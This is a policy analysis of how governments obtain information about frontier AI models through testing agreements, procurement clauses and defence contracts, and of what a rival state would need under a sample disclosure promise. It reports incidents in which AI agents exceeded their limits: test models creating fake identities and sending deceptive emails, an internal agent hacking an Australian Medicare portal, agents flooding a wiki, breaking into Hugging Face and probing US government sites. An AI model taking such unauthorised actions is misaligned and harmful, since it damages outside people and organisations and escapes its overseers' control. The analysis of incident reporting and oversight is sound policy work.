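Nobody has published a list of the companies taking part. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency was talking to developers and wanted "access to all the models". He would not name the companies, and he did not confirm that any had given the NSA an unreleased model or say whether the process was fully running, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*.

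Companies were already giving the government some access before then. At the end of June, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles publicly thanked companies for cooperating on model access and safeguard testing. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of the August meeting that the framework would probably resemble evaluations already in progress. The leading developers probably still let officials test their closed models, partly through the older CAISI agreements. It is unclear how many models, if any, have completed the new process.

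### Can a developer refuse?

On paper, a company can decline to submit a model without breaking any rule in the order. Section 3, which creates the process, ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, defended this approach in August, arguing that a regulatory regime would strangle growth and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through approval.

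Critics think participation is less voluntary than it looks. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the press that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. More cautiously, the law firm Ropes & Gray expects that once most of the industry takes part, customers and officials will begin to treat participation as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out may face informal pressure and damage to its reputation. Something like this may have happened to Meta. Hale (2026) reported in *We hope to sign the agreement soon* that in late June the White House was publicly urging the company to submit its models, as OpenAI and Google had done. Meta attended the White House meeting six weeks later.

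The government treated Anthropic much more harshly. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter about Claude Fable 5, which it had just released, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed an export licence before it could give any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. Anthropic couldn't apply that rule to a public service, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks. When the department lifted the requirement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his staff had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

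"Approve" is a licensing term. The order's ban on mandatory licensing did not prevent any of this, because the ban only limits what Section 3 authorises. Another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export controls. A developer deciding whether to grant "voluntary" access now knows that the Commerce Department can take its newest product off the market by sending a letter.

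Still, the episode is weaker evidence about testing than it first appears, because Anthropic had been working with CAISI since 2024, so the government was not punishing it for refusing to be tested. By Anthropic's account, officials were worried about one technique for getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and the company considered the technique minor. The government has not released the letter, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* pointed out, so its reasons are hard to judge. If anything, the case suggests that cooperating with testers does not protect a developer, which somewhat weakens the incentive to cooperate.

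Companies also have their own reasons to sign these agreements. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds technical and national security expertise to the company's own tests. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, which it probably would not do if it cooperated only out of fear. However, a large developer may also favor a system that smaller rivals find hard to enter.

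A leading American developer of closed models probably can't refuse access for long without expecting trouble over its next release. Smaller companies and those that publish their weights are under much less pressure, mainly because the government hasn't asked for their models. Even a leading developer keeps a good deal of control over which version it submits, how late, and with which documents. All of this pressure concerns a model's release, so the government has no similar occasion to intervene when a developer quietly starts a training run or keeps an incident to itself.

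Pressure on a company also gives State B much less assurance than a legal obligation would. State A can show State B a contract or statute, but it can hardly cite its ability to pressure the company as proof that next year's test results will arrive.

### British access and the joint tests of 2024

UK AISI also relies on consent, since no British law requires developers to submit their models. The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). These are broad statements of intent that also cover matters such as the use of AI in public services. By its own terms, the OpenAI memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and is expected to lead to more sharing of technical information with UK AISI. The detailed terms on which the institute receives models are not public.

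UK AISI's work in 2026 shows that it can get more access than an ordinary customer. In July it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key cyber-safety classifiers turned off, and deliberately gave them internet access. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and that Mythos 5 took 17 of these. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it did not fully understand why the models had moved from the test environment to real targets.

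The government did not need a developer to report this incident, because it happened during the government's own test. Part 3 of the sample promise would have to cover such cases explicitly. If State A promised to report only incidents at its developers' sites, it could leave out those its own testers caused.

The US and British institutes have already tested AI models together. When the US institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, it planned to give both companies safety feedback in collaboration with its British counterpart, according to techyes' *Openai anthropic share models us ai safety institute*. The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They ran separate but complementary tests and published a joint report on each model, in November and December 2024.

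Both reports covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared the new model with older ones. The Claude report also covered safeguards, which the American testers got around in most cases. The institutes cautioned that their time and resources had been limited and that their findings were preliminary. Even so, the reports were quite close to Part 2 of the sample promise, since each was a government summary of dangerous-capability tests on a named model and any other state could read it. But they came out after the models had been released, so a foreign government relying on them would have had no advance warning.

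It is unclear whether the American and British institutes still test models jointly. NIST's May 2026 announcement does not mention a British role, and Nolan describes the July tests as UK AISI's own. Axios reports that it is not publicly known whether a foreign government could be one of the "trusted partners" that see a model early under the new American framework. The institutes may still share findings privately.

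The 2024 arrangement has a large advantage for states that want to reassure each other. If a developer lets both governments test its model, neither has to share the company's secrets with the other, and each can rely on its own staff's findings. But OpenAI and Anthropic were giving access to the institute of a close American ally. A Chinese institute would need the developer's consent and very probably an export licence, because in June 2026 the Commerce Department required one before Anthropic's own foreign employees could use Fable 5.

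## Disclosure terms in general government purchasing rules

Defence contracts and testing agreements cover only the few companies that sign them. A government can reach more sellers by putting one disclosure term into all its AI purchases. No company has a right to sell to the government, so an agency can state the condition when it invites offers and turn away any company that won't accept it. This makes a purchasing condition quicker to impose than a statute, but a developer that can do without government customers can ignore it and sell to everyone else.

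### Reaching a developer through a reseller

Agencies often buy AI from a company that didn't build the model. Suppose a consulting firm sells an agency a chatbot based on a frontier developer's model. The agency has a contract only with the firm, so it normally can't demand anything from the developer. A flow-down clause requires the firm to include the same disclosure duty in its own contract with the developer. The developer then owes the information to the firm, which owes it to the agency. If the developer doesn't provide it, the agency can usually act only against the firm, which may have little influence over a much larger supplier.

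The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central purchasing agency, tried three versions of this arrangement in 2026, all numbered clause 552.239-7001. The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), made the main contractor responsible for any company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system, even if that company was not its subcontractor. In June, GSA divided the supply chain into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote a separate flow-down clause for each.

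Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that the June draft would have reached developers with no part in the main contract. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) wrote in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that some of these companies might not know they were supporting a federal contract. The contractors' association PSC (2026) called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the company that sells their model to the government.

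The final version, issued in September, imposes the flow-down only on subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer, saying that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship" (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). His principle makes sense for protecting data but works badly for learning about models. If the consulting firm runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the developer may never handle government data and so have no obligations under the clause, although it knows far more than the firm about how it trained and tested the model. The firm may still have to report things that only the developer can tell it, such as changes to the model, a problem that The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) raises.

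### What GSA asked for, and what it dropped

The two drafts differed in what contractors had to disclose and how quickly. The June details come from law-firm alerts by Pullin and colleagues, Venable (*GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026) and Crowell & Moring (*GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). "LLM" stands for large language model.

| Information | March draft | June draft |
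|---|---|---|
| Models in use | All AI systems, within 30 days of award | All LLMs and the companies behind them, within 120 days of starting work unless the contract sets another date |
| Changes made to satisfy a government other than the US federal one | Within 30 days of award; also covers commercial standards | Within 30 days of award |
| Security incidents | Any confirmed or suspected incident, within 72 hours of discovery | Incidents affecting the handling of government data, within 72 hours of discovery |
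| Known breaches of the clause | No separate deadline | Within 72 hours |
| Changes that weaken safeguards or increase bias | Within 7 days of identifying them | Within 7 days, or as soon as practicable in an emergency |
| Documents on request | Existing papers on how the system works, its tests, limitations and risks | Proof of compliance, with an exception for trade secrets |

These reports go to the contracting officer, the official who manages the purchase. Incident reports also go to CISA.

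Neither draft provided for notice of training runs or visits to development sites. The March draft came closest to Part 2 of the sample promise, because an agency could request system cards (a developer's published account of a model and its tests) and other information about risks. But the duty covered "existing commercial documentation", so a developer would not have had to write anything new. Under the same draft, contractors were to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a successor model for 30 days before withdrawing the old one, but those 30 days could begin after the new model had gone on public sale.

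The March draft also made onward sharing harder by barring the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents "absent specific legal requirements". A political promise from State A to State B would be unlikely to count as such a requirement.

GSA removed much of the March text in response to industry objections. It dropped the government's licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and a rule that the system must not refuse requests because of the company's own policies. It also replaced a flat ban on foreign AI components with a duty to "maximize the use of" systems under US control. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the June draft.

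GSA issued the final clause on 28 September as a class deviation, a departure from its standard rules that it can apply to a whole category of contracts before formal rulemaking. The clause took effect for new solicitations on 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to its Multiple Award Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking was still a separate process in mid-November, judging by The Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026).

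The final clause covers less than either draft. It applies only when an LLM is a material feature of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that contractors must now report an incident within 72 hours only if it may have affected government data. Read literally, the March wording might have covered the Hugging Face break-in if OpenAI had held such a contract. The final wording would have covered it only if the agents had put government data at risk.

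However, GSA kept the government's power to run its own automated tests on the model, including safety tests. These tests do not depend on a company's candour, so officials could use them to check a developer's claims about a product already in service, though not about one still in development.

### The budget office's memoranda and the defence acts

GSA was partly carrying out instructions from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 tells civilian agencies how to buy AI. Their contracts should settle who owns the data, stop vendors from training public models on non-public government data without consent, and make it easy to switch vendors. For uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, the agency must also be able to monitor how the system performs.

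M-26-04, issued in December 2025, implements an executive order on what the administration calls "unbiased AI", which requires the models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. At a minimum, agencies should obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model or system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. They can ask for more about training, evaluations and filters, but the memorandum discourages demands for sensitive technical data such as model weights.

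The Department of Defense issued its own templates for these rules in October 2026. A vendor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output, and officials can seek information on training and safeguards where the risk justifies it, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) notes that M-26-04 encourages agencies to apply it to national security systems but does not require them to. The classified deployments that would most interest State B may therefore fall outside it.

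An official who follows M-26-04 is looking for political bias. A vendor could satisfy that official without mentioning biological or cyber risks, though its model card might happen to include results on them.

Congress has added requirements through the annual defence authorisation acts. The act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as theft and tampering, and to write it into contracts. It also creates a team to develop a common method for assessing models. Through the framework, the department could learn how well a developer guards its model weights, and officials could eventually compare assessment results across companies. Neither provision gives the department notice of a developer's next training run.

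### What vendors write on a disclosure form

Local governments have asked vendors to describe their AI on a standard form. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines one such form, the AI FactSheet, which has 23 open-ended questions and comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. The researchers collected 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two reviewers scored the answers from one to three for how much they disclosed, and settled disagreements by discussion.

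Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on intended use and its limits. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 got the middle one, and seven had a substantive answer. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images".

Disclosure of performance was no better. Twenty-one forms gave no results, and 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy, without a number. Others gave a number that nobody could check, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on a publicly available dataset.

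The interviews partly explain this. Many vendors treated the form as advertising, partly because the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. They also worried about competitors and legal risk. The coalition mainly checked whether forms were complete, not whether the answers were accurate or technically sound.

None of the vendors interviewed had more than 200 employees, whereas frontier developers have large safety teams and often publish long system cards. Frontier developers could also give fuller answers under a confidential contract than on a public form. Still, they face similar pressures and have more valuable secrets to protect. The better answers sometimes came through conversation. One official said that a vendor had done its best because it "felt safe in the relationship" and did not expect a trap. Passing answers on to State B would make such trust harder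 to build.

The results are a good reason to ask narrower questions. A vendor can answer "Describe your performance metrics" with a sales pitch much more easily than "State the model's score on this test, the date and the version tested."

### Penalties for silence and for lying

An agency can withhold payment if a vendor doesn't deliver a required report, but this can be an even weaker threat than it was under the small defence awards. In August 2025, for example, GSA announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year.

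The agency can also stop using the product or end the contract. GSA's final clause lets the agency suspend use "at any time". If the agency ends the contract because the vendor breached it, the vendor may owe the cost of removing the system, but FedScoop reports that GSA capped this at 25 per cent of the value of the order. For serious misconduct, the government can debar a company from new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. The Department of Defense can also use supply-chain risk designations to exclude a supplier's products. All these measures also hurt the government if its staff depend on the model.

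A contractor that lies to the government faces a heavier penalty than one that stays silent. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered, which gives a developer's engineers a reason to report a false test summary. In July 2025, the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented the cybersecurity of products it sold to agencies.

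The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the decision to pay. M-26-04 asks agencies to treat its requirements as material to eligibility and payment, but the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) that labeling a requirement this way does not by itself make it material. If an agency knows about a breach and keeps paying, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that accepts late or empty reports for a year may weaken its case over a false report it discovers later.

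The act also does little to prevent refusals or vague answers. A developer that openly refuses to answer has not lied, and a claim of "high accuracy" is hard to prove false. Fear of liability may even lead a company's lawyers to remove the figures that would have made its answer useful.

### The secure-software precedent

The US government has already tried self-certification on a large scale. In September 2022, after several serious hacks, OMB told agencies to use only software whose producers attested that they followed secure development practices. A senior officer at the producer, or someone that officer designated, had to sign the attestation, and a wilfully false statement could be a crime. A producer that couldn't meet a requirement could submit a plan to fix the problem, and the agency could seek an extension.

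The scheme's one clear advantage over a flow-down clause was that agencies needed the producer's own attestation even when they bought through a reseller. But it was slow to take effect. CISA did not finish the common form until March 2024, and the first deadline, for critical software, came that June.

Companies mostly used the form to confirm that they followed listed practices, so agencies learned little from it about any particular product. President Biden tried to strengthen it in January 2025 by ordering that companies submit supporting evidence for CISA to check. President Trump removed that requirement in June, and in January 2026 OMB withdrew the whole mandate, calling it unproven and burdensome. Agencies can still ask for the form.

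The withdrawal came about 19 months after the first deadline. That was too little time to show whether the forms made software safer, especially since the government never built the planned system for checking them. The withdrawal does show that one memorandum can end a disclosure scheme that another began. M-25-22, M-26-04 and GSA's class deviation are vulnerable in the same way.

### How far a purchasing condition can go

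Presidents usually base government-wide purchasing conditions on the 1949 Procurement Act, which aims for an "economical and efficient" purchasing system. In 2021, President Biden used it to require federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19, arguing that healthy workers would make contractors more efficient. In *Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), a federal appeals court found that the act probably did not authorise such a broad mandate, and upheld an order blocking it for the states and the trade association that had sued. Another appeals court sided with the president in 2023, but vacated its decision after he ended the mandate.

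The courts have not drawn a precise line, but a condition is legally safer the more closely it relates to what the government is buying. Of the disclosures in the sample promise, an agency can easily justify asking for dangerous-capability results on a model that its staff will use. It can probably also ask about loss-of-control incidents involving that model or a close relative. Notice of every large training run is harder to defend, because a run may produce something that the agency never buys. A visit to a development site is reasonable if the developer is building the agency's product there, and doubtful otherwise.

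Free speech protections set a second limit. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving US money to fight HIV/AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its money pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. A duty to report test scores to a contracting officer is much easier to defend, because the case involved grants and a statement of belief. A rule that made a developer publicly endorse the government's view of AI risk would be close to what the court rejected.

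A government-wide condition that made developers report directly to State B would probably fail without new authority from Congress, because its purpose would be diplomatic and it would do little to make purchasing cheaper or more efficient. State A could argue that avoiding a crisis with a rival is part of its defence ministry's mission, but the vaccine cases suggest that at least some courts would find this too remote from buying software. Developers could also object that their own government was forcing them to speak to a foreign one.

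State A would have a stronger position if the developer reported only to State A, about the product it was selling, and agreed in the contract that State A could pass on a defined summary. State A's message to State B would then be its own speech. The developer's consent matters because the US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose companies' secrets without legal authorisation. The published requirements of GSA's final clause include no such agreement. Instead, the clause requires contractors to disclose whether anyone has modified a model at a foreign government's request, because GSA treats foreign influence as a security risk.

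## What government customers learn compared with what rival states need to know

A government that buys a model mainly wants to know whether it works and whether its staff can use it safely. A rival state, which will never use that model, is more concerned about what the developer is building next and what the other side's military will do with it. Research on verifying AI agreements gives a fairly good idea of what a rival would ask, although most of it concerns treaties to limit AI, which would need stricter checks than the sample promise.

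### What State B would ask

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into two jobs. A state has to check that another state's declarations about its AI chips are true, for example that a declared model got the declared test scores. It also has to check that the other state left nothing out, such as undeclared work in a known data centre or an entire undeclared data centre. Scher and Thiergart also want strong security to keep a model's weights inside the data centre, so that inspectors can monitor every copy in use. Shoker and colleagues, who aim to prevent crises rather than enforce limits, propose that states share incident reports and evaluation results.

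From this work one can derive six things that State B would want to know:

- The size and timing of training runs. Size is sometimes a proxy for risk, as Scher and Thiergart note, and the timing would tell State B roughly when to expect a stronger model.
- The capabilities of unreleased models. State A could use a model for hacking months before the public hears of it.
- The developer's internal use of AI for AI research. If models do much of the work on their successors, progress could speed up without any new data centre for State B's satellites to photograph.
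- The security of model weights. A thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. State A has an obvious reason to be vague here, because State B's own spies are among the likeliest thieves.
- Loss-of-control incidents. An agent that escapes its developer's controls may do damage in State B, which could mistake the damage for a deliberate attack.
- Military intentions. Shoker and colleagues give misperception a prominent part in causing both world wars. A test can show what a model is able to do, but not what a government plans to do with it.

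The table compares these six items with what the US government gets by each route. "Obtained" means the government can count on getting the information for every relevant model or incident. "Partly" means it gets some of the information, or the developer decides how much to give. "Not obtained" means no published term or known practice provides it. The redacted parts of OpenAI's defence agreement and the unpublished testing agreements could change some entries.

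| What State B wants to know | Defence and intelligence contracts | Testing agreements | Purchasing terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and timing of training runs | Not obtained. The passages that The Intercept quotes require no notice of a run. | Not obtained. Axios reports that officials want models close to launch, when the main training is probably over. | Not obtained. Neither of GSA's 2026 drafts asked for it. |
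| Capabilities of unreleased models | Partly. The Intercept found a duty to give briefings and risk forecasts, but no set level of detail. | Partly. NIST says CAISI has tested unreleased models, but developers choose which ones to submit. | Not obtained. M-26-04 asks for a model or system card on the product for sale. |
| Internal use of AI for AI research | Not obtained. The Intercept mentions briefings on current and likely uses, but none specifically on the developer's own research. | Partly. The US–UK joint reports of 2024 covered skill at AI development, not how far a company relied on it. | Not obtained. GSA's final clause covers only models that handle government data. |
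| Security of model weights | Partly. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 orders a security framework for contracts that covers theft. | Not obtained. The work that Rozen and Godoy list mostly concerns safeguards and product flaws. | Not obtained. GSA's final clause requires a report only if an incident may affect government data. |
| Loss-of-control incidents | Partly. DFARS 252.204-7012 requires a report within 72 hours, but only if protected defence information is at stake. | Partly. Nolan describes incidents in UK AISI's own tests, but developers report others voluntarily. | Partly. GSA's final clause sets a 72-hour limit, again only where government data may be affected. |
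| Military intentions | Not obtained. The Intercept describes the department briefing companies on its missions, not the reverse. | Not obtained. The tests NIST describes measure models, not military plans. | Not obtained. M-26-04 need not apply to national security systems, as The Vanguard USA notes. |

None of the 18 entries is "obtained", and 11 are "not obtained". The gaps in the row on training runs do the most harm to the sample promise, because Part 1 depends entirely on that information. The gaps in the row on military intentions matter less, since State A does not need a company to tell it its own plans.

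Even an honest supplier would help with only half of what Baker and colleagues describe, because a customer learns only what the company declares. The customer cannot find a run that the company left out, or learn from its contract with one developer whether another developer or a secret government project has a hidden data centre. To deal with hidden computing, Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory onwards. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to make sure none left.

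Baker and colleagues think staff interviews and protected whistleblower channels would need the least preparation, because neither requires new technology. But the Department of Defense would need a different agreement to ask the OpenAI engineers posted to its commands about the company's next training run.

### Why a customer sees only the finished product

Suppose a navy office buys a model to read engine maintenance logs. It tests the model on 500 old logs whose faults its engineers already know, and the model finds the right fault in 470 of them. The office now knows that the model is 94 per cent accurate on this task, which even the developer may not know. The office still cannot tell whether the model could find an unknown flaw in another country's power grid, because it did not test for that.

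The test also reveals almost nothing about the developer's total computing power. The office sends text to a cloud service and gets text back, and the same chips may serve thousands of other customers in between. The developer sets its price for commercial reasons, so the bill would look the same whether the navy was using a thousandth of the developer's chips or a millionth. The bill also doesn't show the chips that are training the next model.

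The next model is even harder to learn about, partly because its developer may not know what it can do. Shoker and colleagues write that people often discover a model's new capabilities only through further testing after training. The developer does know the size of the training run and when it expects the run to finish, but such facts would be valuable to competitors. A contracting officer has little reason to bargain for them, since they won't help a customer such as the navy use a model to read its logs. The risk forecasts in the 2025 defence awards are a partial exception.

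### What a deployment does reveal

A military that uses AI every day accumulates a great deal of information, most of which it would never want a rival to see. If officers use a model to help plan air defences, for example, their questions show which sites they are worried about, their test datasets show which tasks they hope to hand over, and their error reports show where the system is weak. If State B learned that the model often misses drones flying low over water, it would know how to attack.

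The developer usually has no claim to this information, so State A could share it without asking the company, but State A doesn't want to. Shoker and colleagues observe that states are often reluctant to join security agreements that require much openness about their capabilities.

A statement meant to reassure could also have the opposite effect. Suppose State A announces that its targeting model has passed a strict safety review and that an officer approves every strike. The officer's role may reassure State B, but State B also learns that State A's military uses AI to choose targets, perhaps faster than State B's own staff can. It may then hurry to build something similar.

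Shoker and colleagues suggest that states could get around this by cooperating on safety and keeping the rest to themselves, since research on making models safer is largely separate from research on making them more capable. In one of their examples, a model's knowledge of nuclear physics is a capability, while its refusal to explain how to build a bomb is a safety measure. This approach would work well for, say, the rules by which officers check a model's advice. It works less well for Part 2 of the sample promise, because a summary of dangerous-capability tests mostly covers what the model knows and can do, which states prefer to keep secret.

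### The Australian portal case

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, broke into an Australian government website while researching public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages released to the Australian parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then found a way to run its own instructions on the server of a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read parts of internal files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and described what it obtained as "aggregate health statistics and internal file names" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

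The breach happened on 18 June in the United States, which was early on 19 June in Canberra. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am Canberra time on 10 September.

Part 3 of the sample promise allows 72 hours. If the 72 hours ran from the breach itself, the deadline was 22 June and the email was about 80 days late. If they ran from discovery, the deadline was 15 August at the latest and the email was still at least 25 days late. OpenAI would have missed the deadline either way, though the choice of starting point matters a good deal in other cases.

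OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had waited to give notice because it "wanted to understand more of the facts", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He now thought it better to give notice with partial information. A strict 72-hour term would force a developer to do that, though some early reports would turn out to be wrong.

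The email also went to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed it the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Kwon said his colleagues had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact technical staff (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). If a promise between states doesn't specify who must receive a report, State A could meet the deadline without State B's leaders hearing anything.

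States could also disagree about whether this incident was "serious". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called its impact "relatively minor", while the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters that the incident was "obviously unacceptable". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the data was harmless but a foreign company's software had broken into a government computer. State A could honestly decide that such a case fell below the threshold, and State B would still be angry when it found out.

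OpenAI has had trouble deciding what to disclose. In September it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In a statement quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

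A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, so a 72-hour limit starting then would have expired on 14 July. OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke about it around 20 July, after someone had already alerted the FBI, according to The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In the Medicare case, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without his company's email. By October, OpenAI was using around 7,000 chips and spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. A government with a contractual right to a report would still depend on the company to do that search.

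Developers seem able to give notice within 72 hours when they are monitoring their models. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing, and KBC reported that this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI made the change after a public scandal, and no contract is known to have required it.

### Whether any agreement required earlier notice

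No published American contract term clearly obliged OpenAI to report the Medicare breach sooner. The defence department's 72-hour reporting clause protects defence information, which an Australian statistics portal is very unlikely to have held. GSA's final clause and the voluntary incident practices from CAISI and its partners came out in the autumn, after the Australian government had received notice of the breach.

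The unpublished parts of OpenAI's agreements could contain a duty to report, so the question is still open. Kwon spoke of looking for a standard for the company's "voluntary actions", which suggests that OpenAI did not think anyone could demand the notice, though he may have been thinking only of the organisations its agents had affected. It is also unclear whether OpenAI told Washington before it told Canberra. Even if it had, an American official would have had to decide to pass the news on.

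Being a customer did not get Australia a faster warning of the breach either. Startup Daily's *OpenAI just won a 2nd Australian government contract* (2025) reported that OpenAI had sold software to the Australian Treasury in June 2025 under a one-year, $50,000 contract and had won a second government contract by that October. The contracts may have expired before the breach or lacked any terms on incidents.

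Rogue OpenAI agents targeted websites of the US government, a much larger customer. They used login details found online to reach public data from the Census Bureau, which, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. They also tried and failed to get into an Education Department website. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that OpenAI said it had notified the agencies, but it is unclear when.

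### How much pre-release testing helps

Defenders of the present arrangements can fairly reply that the government has sources other than the navy office. A testing institute is not limited to any customer's tasks, so it can ask about the power grid, and it often works with models whose safeguards the developer has lowered. When a developer submits a model before launch, the government can therefore learn first-hand most of what Part 2 of the sample promise requires.

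Tests can also uncover the behaviour that leads to incidents. OpenAI (2026) describes two cases in which models went beyond the limits of an outside evaluation. Willison (2026) identifies the testers as UK AISI and Irregular, a security company. In Irregular's test, a target's invented name happened to match a real web address. A mistake in the set-up had left the models connected to the internet, and one of them broke into the real website. An institute that sees such behaviour before release can warn the developer and other governments that the model may repeat it.

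But testing before release misses most of what happens earlier. The agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating at the time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). A government test shortly before launch could have come months after the breach. It would also have given the government no notice of the training run and no information about how OpenAI was using the model in its own research.

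Some powerful models may never reach a testing institute, because their developers do not plan to sell them. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face attack, the most severe case it had found, mainly to a "highly capable, internal-only research model", as quoted in MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The American access process depends on a planned release, so it would not cover such a model.

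## When AI companies refuse government work or set conditions

A developer that dislikes a disclosure term can decline the contract, and may lose little by doing so if the sums are as small as those in the 2025 defence awards. The government's stronger threat is to shut the company out of other business as well. The US Department of Defense did this to Anthropic in 2026, though the dispute was about how the military could use the company's model, not about what the company had to disclose.

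### The bargaining condition

Suppose a government offers a developer a contract that requires disclosure. Call the contract's value to the developer *V* and the cost of disclosure *C*, which includes staff time, legal risk and any advantage that competitors gain if the information leaks. If the developer refuses, there is a chance *p* that the government will shut it out of other business, in which case the developer would lose *L*.

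A developer that accepts gains V − C. One that refuses has an expected loss of p × L. It therefore does better to accept when:

V + (p × L) > C

Anthropic's 2025 defence award shows how small V can be. The award was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic has put its annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had passed $65 billion, according to a Reuters report that relied on a single unnamed source. If the department spends the full award, it averages $100 million a year, or about 1.1 per cent of annualised revenue at the end of 2025 and 0.15 per cent in mid-2026.

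Nobody outside the company has published an audit of either revenue figure, and annualised revenue is only a short period's sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic was also preparing to offer shares to the public, as Huamani (2026) noted in *Judge*, which gave it a reason to present its growth favourably. But the conclusion would hold even if the true figure for mid-2026 were half the reported one, because the award would still be worth only 0.3 per cent of revenue. The department has committed far less than the full value of the award.

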